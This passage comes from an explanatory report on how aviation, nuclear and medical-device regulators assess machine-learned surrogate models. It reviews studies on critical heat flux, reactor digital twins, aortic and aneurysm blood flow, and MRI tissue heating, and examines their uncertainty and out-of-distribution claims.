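The shift method for landing distance fits EASA's request for a generalisation bound quite well, provided the authority accepts the input distribution. The requirement on the operational design domain is harder to meet, because EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of it, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). Testing every combination of ten values for each of 15 inputs would take 10¹⁵ simulations. Developers therefore need another argument that the untested combinations are harmless, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in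 Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA doesn't specify which tools or processes to use.

The SAE/EUROCAE standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to give both authorities a common method. It covers the development process, from setting requirements and managing data to training and verifying the model and checking that the version installed on the aircraft performs like the trained one. The FAA is concerned that the standard puts too much weight on this process and too little on testing the finished model. A draft presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) treats a deployed model like other software, which is either correct or incorrect and is qualified only if correct. For a surrogate, "correct" again has to mean within a stated margin of error.

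All three bodies are starting with less critical functions. Aviation grades these by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will not initially accept machine learning in items at levels A or B, and the first issue of ED-324 goes no higher than level C.

The FAA's first example, at level D, is close to an onboard surrogate. Collins Aerospace used a compact network to replace a computationally intensive algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating domain, its training data, and test results. It then agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, without relaxing the usual assurance requirements.

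Most of the newer documents were still unfinished in autumn 2026:

- **EASA's concept paper.** Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August.
- **EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07.** These are detailed specifications that EASA wrote in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and published in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026. As Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports, EASA had still not responded to them in September, and a second proposal for individual areas of aviation was yet to come.
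- **ARP6983/ED-324.** The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.
- **The FAA's roadmap.** The FAA published it in 2024 as a strategy, without detailed certification rules. Applicants agree the evidence with the agency case by case.

### The gap for design analysis

These documents mostly concern systems in operation. The first issue of ED-324 covers machine learning in airborne and air-traffic systems, so it doesn't cover a surrogate that engineers use only in a design office. The FAA's criteria likewise apply to the deployed system.

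EASA is handling AI tools separately from the rulemaking task, according to Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The task's terms of reference name approved design organisations among those affected, so later rules may apply to their work, but being named does not by itself create any requirement for their surrogates.

EASA states its position most clearly in its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities. A tool may not need qualification if an approved organisation fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the organisation relies on an output for a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

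By that test, an engineer who uses a surrogate to search for a wing shape and then runs the solver on the final design may not need to qualify the surrogate. The case is less clear when a detector sends only flagged cases to the solver, because the engineer still relies on the surrogate's unchecked output for the rest. A manufacturer that used the fuel-tank surrogate to calculate the exposure figure in a certification report, without repeating the simulations, would be relying on unverified output and would need to qualify the surrogate. The paper sets no error limit, coverage target or detection rate for such a surrogate.

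## Nuclear reactors: critical heat flux, accident transients and licensing

The owner of a US reactor must analyse accidents such as a failed coolant pump or a broken pipe, and show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that safety limits hold in each. One limit applies to the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. In a realistic analysis, uncertainty in the calculation reduces the margin to the limit, and estimating that uncertainty takes many runs of a slow solver. Some inputs vary at random and others have a fixed value that nobody knows exactly, so engineers may have to nest one set of samples inside the other, which takes 10,000 runs with 100 samples in each set.

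A surrogate can supply those runs quickly, but it adds its own error. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) observed in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* that most nuclear studies that used a surrogate to estimate a solver's uncertainty left out the uncertainty of the surrogate itself.

Data are also scarcest for serious accidents, where the analysis matters most. These accidents are rare, and according to the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), plant instruments usually record too little detail to test a solver's individual models. Data from routine operation can have gaps too. At SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor, the control rods have a range of 600 mm, but the operating history that Wu and colleagues used covers only about 100 mm of it, and unevenly.

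### Critical heat flux

In most power reactors, water cools the fuel. Boiling helps because each bubble carries heat away, but only up to a limit called the critical heat flux (CHF), measured in kilowatts per square metre of surface. Above this limit, vapour separates the water from the fuel's metal casing, heat escapes far more slowly, and the metal's temperature can jump. This can happen through departure from nucleate boiling, in which bubbles form so fast that they merge into a layer of vapour on the surface. It can also happen through dryout, in which most of the flow is already vapour and the thin film of water left on the surface disappears. Overpredicting CHF is the dangerous error because it would lead engineers to allow too much power.

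In October 2023, a task force of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency launched an international benchmark for predicting critical heat flux with machine learning. According to Wu and colleagues, the first phase received 47 submissions from 30 institutions, and uncertainty is a major task in the plan for the second phase.

The benchmark uses 24,579 measurements of critical heat flux that the NRC published. They come from 60 sources and some 70 years of experiments in which water flowed through an evenly heated tube. Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, removed about 1,700 measurements because of imprecise records or unstable flow. They trained a small network on 80% of the rest and kept 10% for the final test. The network's root-mean-square relative error was 10.1%. On the benchmark data, the same error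 is 36% for a widely used lookup table and 66% for an older formula.

One of the network's inputs needs care. The outlet quality is, roughly, the share of the flow that has turned to vapour by the end of the tube:

quality = (h_out − h_liquid) / (h_vapour − h_liquid)

h_out = h_in + 4ΦL / (GD)

Here h_in and h_out are the energy per kilogram of the water entering and leaving, and h_liquid and h_vapour are the values for liquid and vapour at the boiling point. Φ is the heat flux, L and D are the tube's heated length and diameter, and G is the mass flow per unit of area. Each measurement is taken when Φ equals the CHF, so a network that received both the quality and the inlet temperature could calculate the CHF from the heat balance without learning anything about boiling. Cazzola and colleagues therefore withheld the inlet conditions and used only pressure, G, L, D and quality. An engineer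 who knows the inlet conditions but not the quality would have to search for a heat flux that satisfies the heat balance and matches the network's prediction, and the reported errors don't cover that step.

### Intervals for critical heat flux

The team compared several ways of producing 95% intervals. Two were conformal methods, of which one used a constant width and the other scaled the width by a second network's estimate of the error. In the remaining methods, the network learned its uncertainty during training. One network output a variance, another predicted the interval's lower and upper limits, and a Bayesian network combined a learned variance with a distribution over its weights. The table gives the basic version of each method.

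| Method | Relative error | Average margin, as a share of the prediction | Coverage on test measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 10.1% | 31.4% either side | 93.1% |
| Conformal, scaled width | 10.1% | 22.8% either side | 96.9% |
| Learned variance | 10.8% | 20.8% either side | 97.2% |
| Learned limits | 10.1% | 19.2% below, 28.7% above | 96.0% |
| Bayesian | 11.1% | 17.5% either side | 95.6% |

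The Bayesian network had the narrowest intervals and came closest to the target coverage, but its predictions were the least accurate. The team kept only the versions of the learned-variance and Bayesian networks that reached this target, so their good coverage is partly due to selection.

The constant margin was 302 kW/m², which is about half of a predicted CHF of 600 kW/m² but only 5% of a predicted 6,000 kW/m². The method's coverage was 93.1%, about two percentage points below its target. Chance could explain this shortfall, since with only 300 calibration measurements it typically moves coverage by more than a percentage point. Cazzola and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the margin being constant, but a constant margin doesn't lower the overall coverage of a conformal method.

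The paper also reports an "uncertainty calibration" score, which is highest when the measured value equals the prediction and drops to zero at the edge of the interval. A developer can therefore raise the score by widening every interval, and it does not measure calibration in the usual sense.

### Margins across flow regimes

Critical heat flux usually occurs through departure from nucleate boiling when the outlet quality is below about 0.25, and through dryout when it is above 0.5. For all the methods, the estimated uncertainty tended to be higher in the transition between the two. The Bayesian network's margins were mostly 5–30% at qualities below 0.25 and reached 60% in the transition. With the scaled conformal method, some margins in the transition exceeded 100% of the prediction. This puts the lower limit below zero, so an engineer cannot use it to determine how much power is safe.

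Cazzola and colleagues conclude that the networks identified the change of regime without explicit supervision. The pattern matches what experts expect, but the paper reports only the width of the intervals in each regime, not their coverage, so it is unclear whether they contain 95% of the measurements in the transition. The misses may well be uneven, since one version of the learned-variance network covered 99% of the test measurements but its few misses were at low predicted CHF. The team suspects that this network's margins were too narrow there and too wide at high CHF.

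The Bayesian network attributed a standard deviation of 2.2% to uncertainty in its weights and 8.6% to scatter in the data. The paper takes this to confirm that the variability is intrinsic to the physics. The result does not establish that, because a learned variance also absorbs errors from a poor fit and would include differences between the instruments of 60 sources.

### Learning from experiments instead of a solver

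A CHF network learns from measurements, so strictly speaking it is not a surrogate. It would replace a formula or lookup table inside a solver. Its intervals refer to measured values, so they aren't affected by a solver's bias. But the measurements have scatter, so aleatoric uncertainty matters more than it does for most surrogates.

Checking a flagged input would take a new experiment instead of a solver run, so the practical fallback is an older formula with a larger error.

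The experiments also used evenly heated single tubes, whereas a reactor core contains bundles of rods whose heating varies along their length. The measured coverage may therefore not carry over to a reactor. Even for tubes, the test was fairly easy because the team included data from each source in both training and testing, so the results don't show how the network would perform on a new laboratory's experiments.

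### Loss of flow in EBR-II

For accidents that develop over time, developers must rely mostly on simulations. In *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins*, Wang, Dinh and Lin (2023) used the GOTHIC solver to simulate pump failures in Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor that closed in 1994. They treated the solver's results as ground truth.

Their networks serve as a digital twin, a model that tracks the state of a plant from its sensor readings. The networks use 12 quantities, including flow rates and pump speeds, to estimate the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which operators can't observe directly. The twin is part of an experimental system that recommends actions to operators, so a wrong estimate could lead to a wrong recommendation.

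In each simulated accident, one pump slows down and a second may speed up to compensate. The team defined a moment in an accident as OOD, or "uncovered", if the network's prediction error there exceeds a limit. It rejected defining OOD by accident type because a mild accident and a severe one can begin in the same way, so a network trained on one may be accurate for the start of the other. It also rejected input ranges because they ignore the physical links between inputs.

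The detector was the network's epistemic standard deviation. The first test used a feedforward network with Monte Carlo dropout. The team set the error limit at the 99th percentile of the errors on the training data, and the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the standard deviations on the same data.

| Accidents in the test | Bad predictions flagged | Good predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|
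| 6 more severe than in training | 2,442 of 2,482 | 94 of 1,520 |
| 4 similar to training | 0 of 79 | 5 of 2,589 |
| 3 without help from the second pump | 3,809 of 3,815 | 98 of 186 |
| All | 6,251 of 6,376 (98%) | 197 of 4,295 (5%) |

The overall figures are very good, but the detector missed all 79 bad predictions in the familiar accidents. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because those errors were below 5 °C. The misses still suggest that the detector recognised unfamiliar accidents but had little ability to find errors within familiar ones.

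The second test used recurrent networks, which keep track of earlier readings, and a more complicated set of accidents, 54 for training and 14 for evaluation. Disagreement within an ensemble of ten networks was the best detector. Wang and colleagues count a trusted prediction as a positive, the reverse of the usual convention for OOD detectors, so their true-positive rate is the share of good predictions the detector accepts, and their false-positive rate is the share of bad ones it accepts.

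| How the team set the thresholds | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Error limit and alarm threshold from training data | 87% (2,990 of 3,449) | 12% (978 of 8,129) |
| Error limit of 1.5 °C, alarm threshold from training data | 69% (3,968 of 5,773) | 0% (0 of 5,805) |
| Error limit of 1.5 °C, alarm threshold tuned on the evaluation accidents | 99% (5,687 of 5,773) | 0.05% (3 of 5,805) |

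Only the first row uses thresholds that the developers could have set before seeing the new accidents. With those thresholds, operators would have received about one in eight of the bad predictions without a warning. The second row looks safer partly because the new error limit reclassified 2,324 bad predictions as good, although the predictions themselves were the same.

For the last row, the team chose the alarm threshold that minimised a cost:

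cost = 3 × (bad predictions accepted) + 1 × (good predictions rejected)

This reduced the cost from 1,805 in the second row to 95. But the team tuned the threshold on the same 14 accidents it used to report the result, so the 99% does not come from an independent test. The best threshold was also far above any uncertainty the network produced on its training data, and Wang and colleagues advise caution in choosing such a value. The number of predictions makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because successive moments in one accident are closely related.

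### Comparing methods on known noise and a real reactor

Wu and colleagues, one of whom works at the NRC, compared dropout, ensembles, Bayesian networks, Gaussian processes and conformal prediction. They released a preprint in 2025 and published the journal version in *Nuclear Science and Engineering* in June 2026.

They first used artificial data with known noise, whose standard deviation rose from 0.1 at the ends of the range to 1.0 in the middle. Dropout, the Gaussian process and constant-width conformal prediction all gave bands of nearly constant width. For the conformal method, the band was too wide at the ends and too narrow in the middle. The Gaussian process could not have adapted much, because the team had set it up to assume constant noise. The Bayesian network adapted slightly and covered the most points.

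The ensemble came close to the true band, and so did conformal prediction with a width scaled by XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Scaling the width with a neural network gave a worse result because the network predicted the local errors poorly.

The second problem was predicting the neutron flux along fuel assemblies in SAFARI-1, where the measurements have a statistical error of about 7%. Ensembles gave the narrowest 95% bands, dropout the widest, and Bayesian networks were in between. Wu and colleagues suggest that ensembles may understate the uncertainty where the data vary a lot and that dropout may overstate it where the data are stable. They report no coverage figures, so we can't tell from the comparison which method's bands were the right width. The networks also differed in size, which may explain part of the difference in width.

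The team did not try conformal prediction on the reactor data and knew of no earlier nuclear application. The CHF study has since provided one. Wu and colleagues also want uncertainty to grow outside the training range, but neither comparison reports testing whether it does.

They also note that engineers have few quantitative measures for verifying and validating machine-learned models. The team's proposed framework is still tentative. Developers also need a measurable way to decide whether a model applies to conditions outside its training data, which is essential for new reactor designs with little operating history. For licensing, others must be able to reproduce the model, from data processing to final evaluation.

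### How the NRC assesses an analysis method

The NRC's process centres on the evaluation model, which is the whole framework for calculating an accident, including the solvers, assumptions, input values and procedures for using them. A surrogate in a licensing calculation would be part of this model. Regulatory Guide 1.203 sets out principles for developers to use in building and assessing an evaluation model, and the 2005 review document contains guidance for NRC staff on judging the result. The NRC (2006) explained when it issued both documents that a proposal to use an unapproved model should trigger a review.

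An applicant can make the calculation demonstrably conservative or make it realistic and quantify its uncertainty. The review document requires the combined uncertainty of the code and its application to be smaller than the design margin. Suppose a solver predicts a peak cladding temperature 140 degrees below the limit, with an uncertainty of 120 degrees, so the margin is large enough. If a surrogate replaces the solver and adds an independent uncertainty of 80 degrees, the total becomes √(120² + 80²) = 144 degrees, which exceeds the margin. Most of the studies that Wu and colleagues surveyed left out the surrogate's uncertainty, which in this example would make the margin wrongly appear large enough.

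The rules also require developers to assess every model over the entire range of conditions in the accident and to state the limits within which it applies. Reviewers check that the program stops if a required input is outside an acceptable range, or that an independent check does the same. Because these range checks test each input separately, they would miss an untested combination of pressure and flow if both values were within their acceptable ranges.

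Two further requirements would affect surrogates in particular:

- **A frozen version.** Developers must run their assessments on the exact version they submit, because even small changes can have unintended effects. Retraining a surrogate on flagged cases, which works well in car design, would create a new version whose earlier tests might no longer count.
- **No compensating errors.** Developers must compare predictions with all the important measured variables, so that a good value for one doesn't result from errors that cancel. A surrogate that outputs only the peak temperature would make this hard to check.

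Approval is also specific to the use. In a guide on realistic calculations of emergency cooling, the NRC lists acceptable models but still requires applicants to justify them for their own plant.

### The NRC on machine-learned models

The NRC began reviewing its rules for AI in June 2023 and published a report in October 2024 covering the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. On a web page last updated in November 2026, the NRC describes the existing framework as "generally sufficient" but says more guidance may help in targeted areas. The page uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence*, the agency changed the term in its communications after an executive order in September 2026, and both terms refer to the same technologies.

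The review found potential gaps in 71 guides. One of the eight categories is "special computations". According to Nuclear Engineering International, AI is especially suitable for these computations where training databases exist. CHF prediction fits that description. The *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, states that using AI to design reactors or set a plant's technical specifications will bring additional requirements.

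*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) presents the NRC's follow-up work. The review had recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and documenting computations and predictions. It had found that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily fill the gaps. The working group preferred use-specific guidance over new regulations and considered making no changes one of the less desirable options.

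Dennis notes that until such guidance exists, applicants and reviewers will find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. Dennis says that meeting before the formal application and sharing draft reports have already proved useful.

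## Medical devices: blood flow, implant heating and regulatory review

Physics solvers can estimate quantities that are hard to measure in a living patient, such as the friction of blood against an artery wall or the heat that a scanner deposits in tissue. A surrogate could provide these estimates within minutes of a scan. But a hospital can't choose its patients the way a carmaker chooses which designs to simulate, and the training anatomies are often synthetic or come from a few dozen people. There is little public evidence on how medical surrogates perform under these conditions. The two blood-flow studies described next tested surrogates on unfamiliar anatomies but did not test their calibration.

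### Aortas unlike the training set

*Synthetic Dataset Generation, Physical Consistency and Active Learning for Shape-Informed Surrogate Modeling* (Romor, Schussnig and colleagues, 2026) describes neural networks that predict velocity, pressure and wall shear stress at peak flow in the aorta, the large artery that leaves the heart. The researchers started from 5,000 synthetic healthy aortas, all generated by varying the dimensions of one reference shape. After discarding failed and implausible simulations, they trained on 4,560 and tested on 100.

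The team then tested one network on two outside datasets. The first contains synthetic aortas modelled on patients with coarctation, a narrowing of the aorta. The second is the Vascular Model Repository, a public collection of vessels from medical images.

| Test aortas | Median velocity error |
|---|---|
| Synthetic and healthy, like the training set | 2% |
| Modelled on coarctation patients | 69% |
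| Vascular Model Repository | 183% |

For the typical Repository aorta, the surrogate's error was higher than the 100% error of a network that predicted motionless blood everywhere.

Romor and colleagues blame the range of training shapes, not the network. The error in reconstructing the aortas' shapes hardly changed between 512 and 4,096 training cases, which supports their explanation because it means most of the later simulations added little new geometry. However, they tested only one of their two architectures on the outside collections. They also had to fit each outside aorta to their reference shape first, and they note that the quality of the fit depends on where the vessels were cut.

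Data cleaning may have contributed too. The team discarded aortas with a pressure drop above 5 mmHg as non-physiological. Because a narrowing increases the pressure drop, this probably removed some of the shapes most like coarctation.

The study did not test a detector. On a two-dimensional map of the shapes, the Repository aortas lay far from the training data, while the coarctation cases clustered in a few small regions. A distance check might therefore catch the Repository aortas more easily than the coarctation cases, but such a map is too crude to confirm this.

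The equation residual was high on the familiar aortas with the largest errors, and the team proposes it as an error estimate. But their version uses the pressure and the rate of change of velocity from the solver's solution, so computing it for a new patient would require the solver run that the surrogate is meant to replace. The team also measured how much predictions varied when they randomly switched off network connections, but they used this variation only to choose extra training cases and did not compare it with the error.

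The surrogate's error in wall shear stress was around 2% on familiar aortas, but in the case for which the team reports mesh errors, the solver's own average wall shear stress differed by 27% from its value on the finest mesh.

### Brain aneurysms

An aneurysm is a bulge in a weakened artery wall, and one that bursts in the brain is often fatal. Treatment is also risky, so doctors want to know which aneurysms are dangerous. In *Graph Deep Learning for Intracranial Aneurysm Blood Flow Simulation and Risk Assessment*, Garnier, Jeken-Rico and colleagues (2025) built a surrogate for blood flow inside aneurysms. They first trained it on shapes from a set of 101 aneurysms, each extracted from the geometry of a real vessel and attached to a standardised artery. They then trained it further on 13 patients' geometries, with several inflow patterns. The surrogate predicts the blood's velocity 0.01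 seconds ahead and repeats this about 80 times to cover one heartbeat.

The average velocity error inside the bulge was 2.8 mm/s on ten held-out standardised aneurysms. It rose to 5.4 mm/s on five public-challenge aneurysms, which differed from the training cases in shape and inflow.

Wall shear stress, which the team computed from the predicted velocities, was much less accurate. In one of the five aneurysms, the solver's average over the bulge was 3.34 pascals and the surrogate was off by 1.17, or 35%. The other four averaged 0.29 pascals, with a mean error of 0.11, or 38%. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that the predictions are within 5% of the solver on key measures including wall shear stress.

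The team also combined flow speed and three measures of wall shear into a risk score, where 1 or more counts as moderate risk.

| Aneurysm | Score from solver | Score from surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| LA1 | 1.00 (moderate) | 1.25 (moderate) |
| LA2 | 0.75 (low) | 1.00 (moderate) |
| P | 0.50 (low) | 0.50 (low) |
| Pcom | 0.75 (low) | 0.75 (low) |
| RA | 0.75 (low) | 1.00 (moderate) |

The surrogate's risk scores are all within 0.25 of the solver's, but two of the five aneurysms change category. Garnier and colleagues suggest that the surrogate's score for RA reveals a risk that the usual clinical score misses. The solver rated RA as low risk, so surrogate error is the simpler explanation. Garnier and colleagues also say that the risk score is only for comparing the surrogate with the solver, and that researchers have not agreed on a measure that predicts rupture.

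The surrogate provides no uncertainty estimate. Researchers have linked both very high and very low wall shear stress to rupture, so an error in either direction is unsafe. A doctor would therefore need an interval with reliable upper and lower bounds, rather than a one-sided margin like the one for landing distance.

### When the intended patients are out of distribution

Training sets can fail to represent the patient population. The surrogate in *Learning Unsteady Aneurysm Hemodynamics with Physics-Informed DeepONets* (2026) was trained on a single idealised abdominal aortic aneurysm, and its performance on real patients' anatomies is untested.

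*Inpainting physics* (2026) uses a larger collection of brain aneurysms, but many are slight variants of the same real ones. If developers split such a collection at random, variants of one patient's aneurysm can end up in both the training and test sets, which makes the test a poor measure of accuracy on new patients. The paper also keeps a second collection only for testing, which is a better check. However, that collection uses a different model of blood flow, so a larger error there could come from either the aneurysm shapes or the flow model.

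Realistic virtual patients reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Real-Time Surrogate Modeling for Personalized Blood Flow Prediction and Hemodynamic Analysis* (2026) describes a virtual population that preserves the correlations found in a clinical dataset. The surrogate rejects physiologically impossible inputs, but this check doesn't detect novelty, because a sick patient's measurements are possible even if nothing like them occurs in the training data. On real clinical data, the paper reports satisfactory correlations for cardiac output and better ones for blood pressure near the heart. These correlations don't test calibration, because a correlation can be high even if every prediction is too low by the same amount.

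Counting simulations also overstates the evidence, because six runs of one patient's artery with different inflow patterns still cover only one anatomy. A 90% conformal interval therefore needs at least nine calibration patients rather than nine runs, or nine patients per disease group if each group needs its own guarantee. The five challenge aneurysms would be too few for even one group.

Running the solver on a flagged patient's case is realistic when there is time. Garnier and colleagues estimate that a detailed simulation takes three to four hours, though someone with expertise has to set it up.

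### Tissue heating in MRI

An MRI scanner sends radio waves into the body, and tissue absorbs part of their energy as heat. The specific absorption rate (SAR) is the power absorbed per kilogram of tissue. Safety limits apply to its local peak, which depends on the patient's anatomy and position. The scanner can't measure this peak directly.

Underestimation is the more dangerous error because the estimate determines how much power the scanner may use. Suppose the limit is 10 watts per kilogram and a network estimates a peak of 8 for a planned scan. The operator could then raise the power by 25%. If the true peak for the planned scan was 12, the increase would raise it to 15, which is 50% above the limit, and the patient could be burned. If the true peak was only 6, the operator would use less power than the limit allows, and the main effect would be a slower scan or a poorer image.

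*Personalized local SAR prediction for parallel transmit neuroimaging at 7T* reports that most manufacturers impose safety margins of up to 300% on one type of high-field scanning, which restricts image quality.

*Conditional safety margins for less conservative peak local SAR assessment* proposes a margin that depends on the estimate. It uses simulations of 23 people's bodies to find how the true peak varies among cases with the same estimated peak s. The margin m(s) then satisfies:

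P(true peak > s + m(s), given that the estimate is s) ≤ ε

Here ε is the accepted probability of underestimation. The conventional approach multiplies every estimate by one factor. In a hypothetical example, the true peak might reach 4 when the estimate is 2, but never exceed 10 when the estimate is 8. A single factor would have to be 2 to cover the first case, which would turn the estimate of 8 into 16. A conditional margin would add 2 in both cases.

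The study applied this method to five ways of estimating the peak, including one that uses a neural network. The method calculates the margin from the estimator's past errors and does not use the network's own uncertainty. Two patients with the same estimate therefore get the same margin, even if one has an anatomy quite unlike the 23 bodies.

The small number of bodies also limits how low ε can credibly be. The user can choose any value, but very low ones rely on the fitted probability distribution. If each body counts as one calibration case, conformal prediction's ranking argument can't guarantee a risk of underestimation below 1 in 24 for the next patient.

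Movement during the scan also causes shift. In *Using U‐Nets to Predict the Effects of Head Motion*, Blanter, Plumley and colleagues (2026) trained networks on simulations of five body models to update the SAR calculation as the head moves. They note that without such updates, movement requires large safety margins. By the same ranking argument, five bodies could support a guarantee no better than 1 in 6.

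All these studies concern tissue, not implants. A metal implant can absorb energy from the scanner and heat up, and a surrogate that predicts this heating would have to cover the implant's shape and position as well as the patient's anatomy. Researchers can hardly check such a model by measuring thermal damage in patients, but they can measure an implant's heating on a laboratory bench.

### How the required evidence depends on the decision

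Implant heating is one of the examples in FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained its 2023 guidance of the same name. The guidance builds on V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. Both start from the decision that the model will support:

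1. State the question, such as whether an implant will resist fracture under the worst expected load.
2. State the model's role in answering it, including any laboratory, animal or clinical data that will be used alongside.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision for the patient.
4. Choose evidence whose rigour matches that risk.

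A wrong decision based on an aneurysm surrogate could lead to a fatal rupture or unnecessary brain surgery. The surrogate's influence would be fairly low if doctors treated its output as one item among several, and high if the output alone determined the treatment. Greater influence would raise the risk and therefore require more evidence. Laboratory validation, for example, can use one test sample, several, or a statistically meaningful number, and a medium risk could justify using several.

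The consequence of a wrong decision is assessed regardless of the model's quality. Good calibration would therefore not lower the consequence rating, though a manufacturer could offer it as evidence that the model is credible. Neither document sets a numerical pass mark. An FDA panellist said the final judgement often depends mainly on the manufacturer's justification.

The guidance does not fully cover neural surrogates. According to FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program*, it covers physics-based models and excludes standalone machine learning. In the webinar, the FDA presenter called a network trained on a physics model's results a hybrid, and said that the guidance applies only to the physics part. The presenter advised assessing the two parts separately as far as possible and discussing the network with the agency early.

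If the solver and the network are assessed separately, a manufacturer might show that the solver agrees with laboratory tests and that the network agrees with the solver on synthetic anatomies, without testing the network on the intended patients. The FDA programme page lists two related problems: scarce data from living patients and insufficient methods for judging whether an individual virtual patient is acceptable.

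### Newer FDA documents on machine learning

The most relevant newer document is a January 2025 draft on devices with AI software, which recommends what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage the software throughout its life. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says that, under the draft, developers should validate performance across representative populations and monitor for drift after release. For a blood-flow surrogate, such validation would mean testing on real patients with the disease in question.

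The FDA's draft guidance on AI was still not final in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made finalising it a top priority for the following 12 months. The draft covers AI inside a device, so it does not obviously apply to a surrogate that a manufacturer uses only to design a stent.

The FDA finalized its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in August 2025. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes in advance which changes a manufacturer will make to its AI software and how it will assess them. These changes could include retraining a surrogate on data from flagged patients, which makes the FDA's approach more flexible than that of the US nuclear regulator, which expects a frozen version. FDA guidance is not legally binding.

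In August 2026, the FDA published a narrower discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper grades risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, much as V&V 40 combines influence and consequence.

The closest counterpart to V&V 40 for machine learning is another draft from January 2025, which sets out seven steps for establishing a model's credibility. Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the draft covers only decisions about drugs. The FDA acknowledges in the draft that uncertainty about a model's accuracy is hard to interpret, explain or quantify, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).
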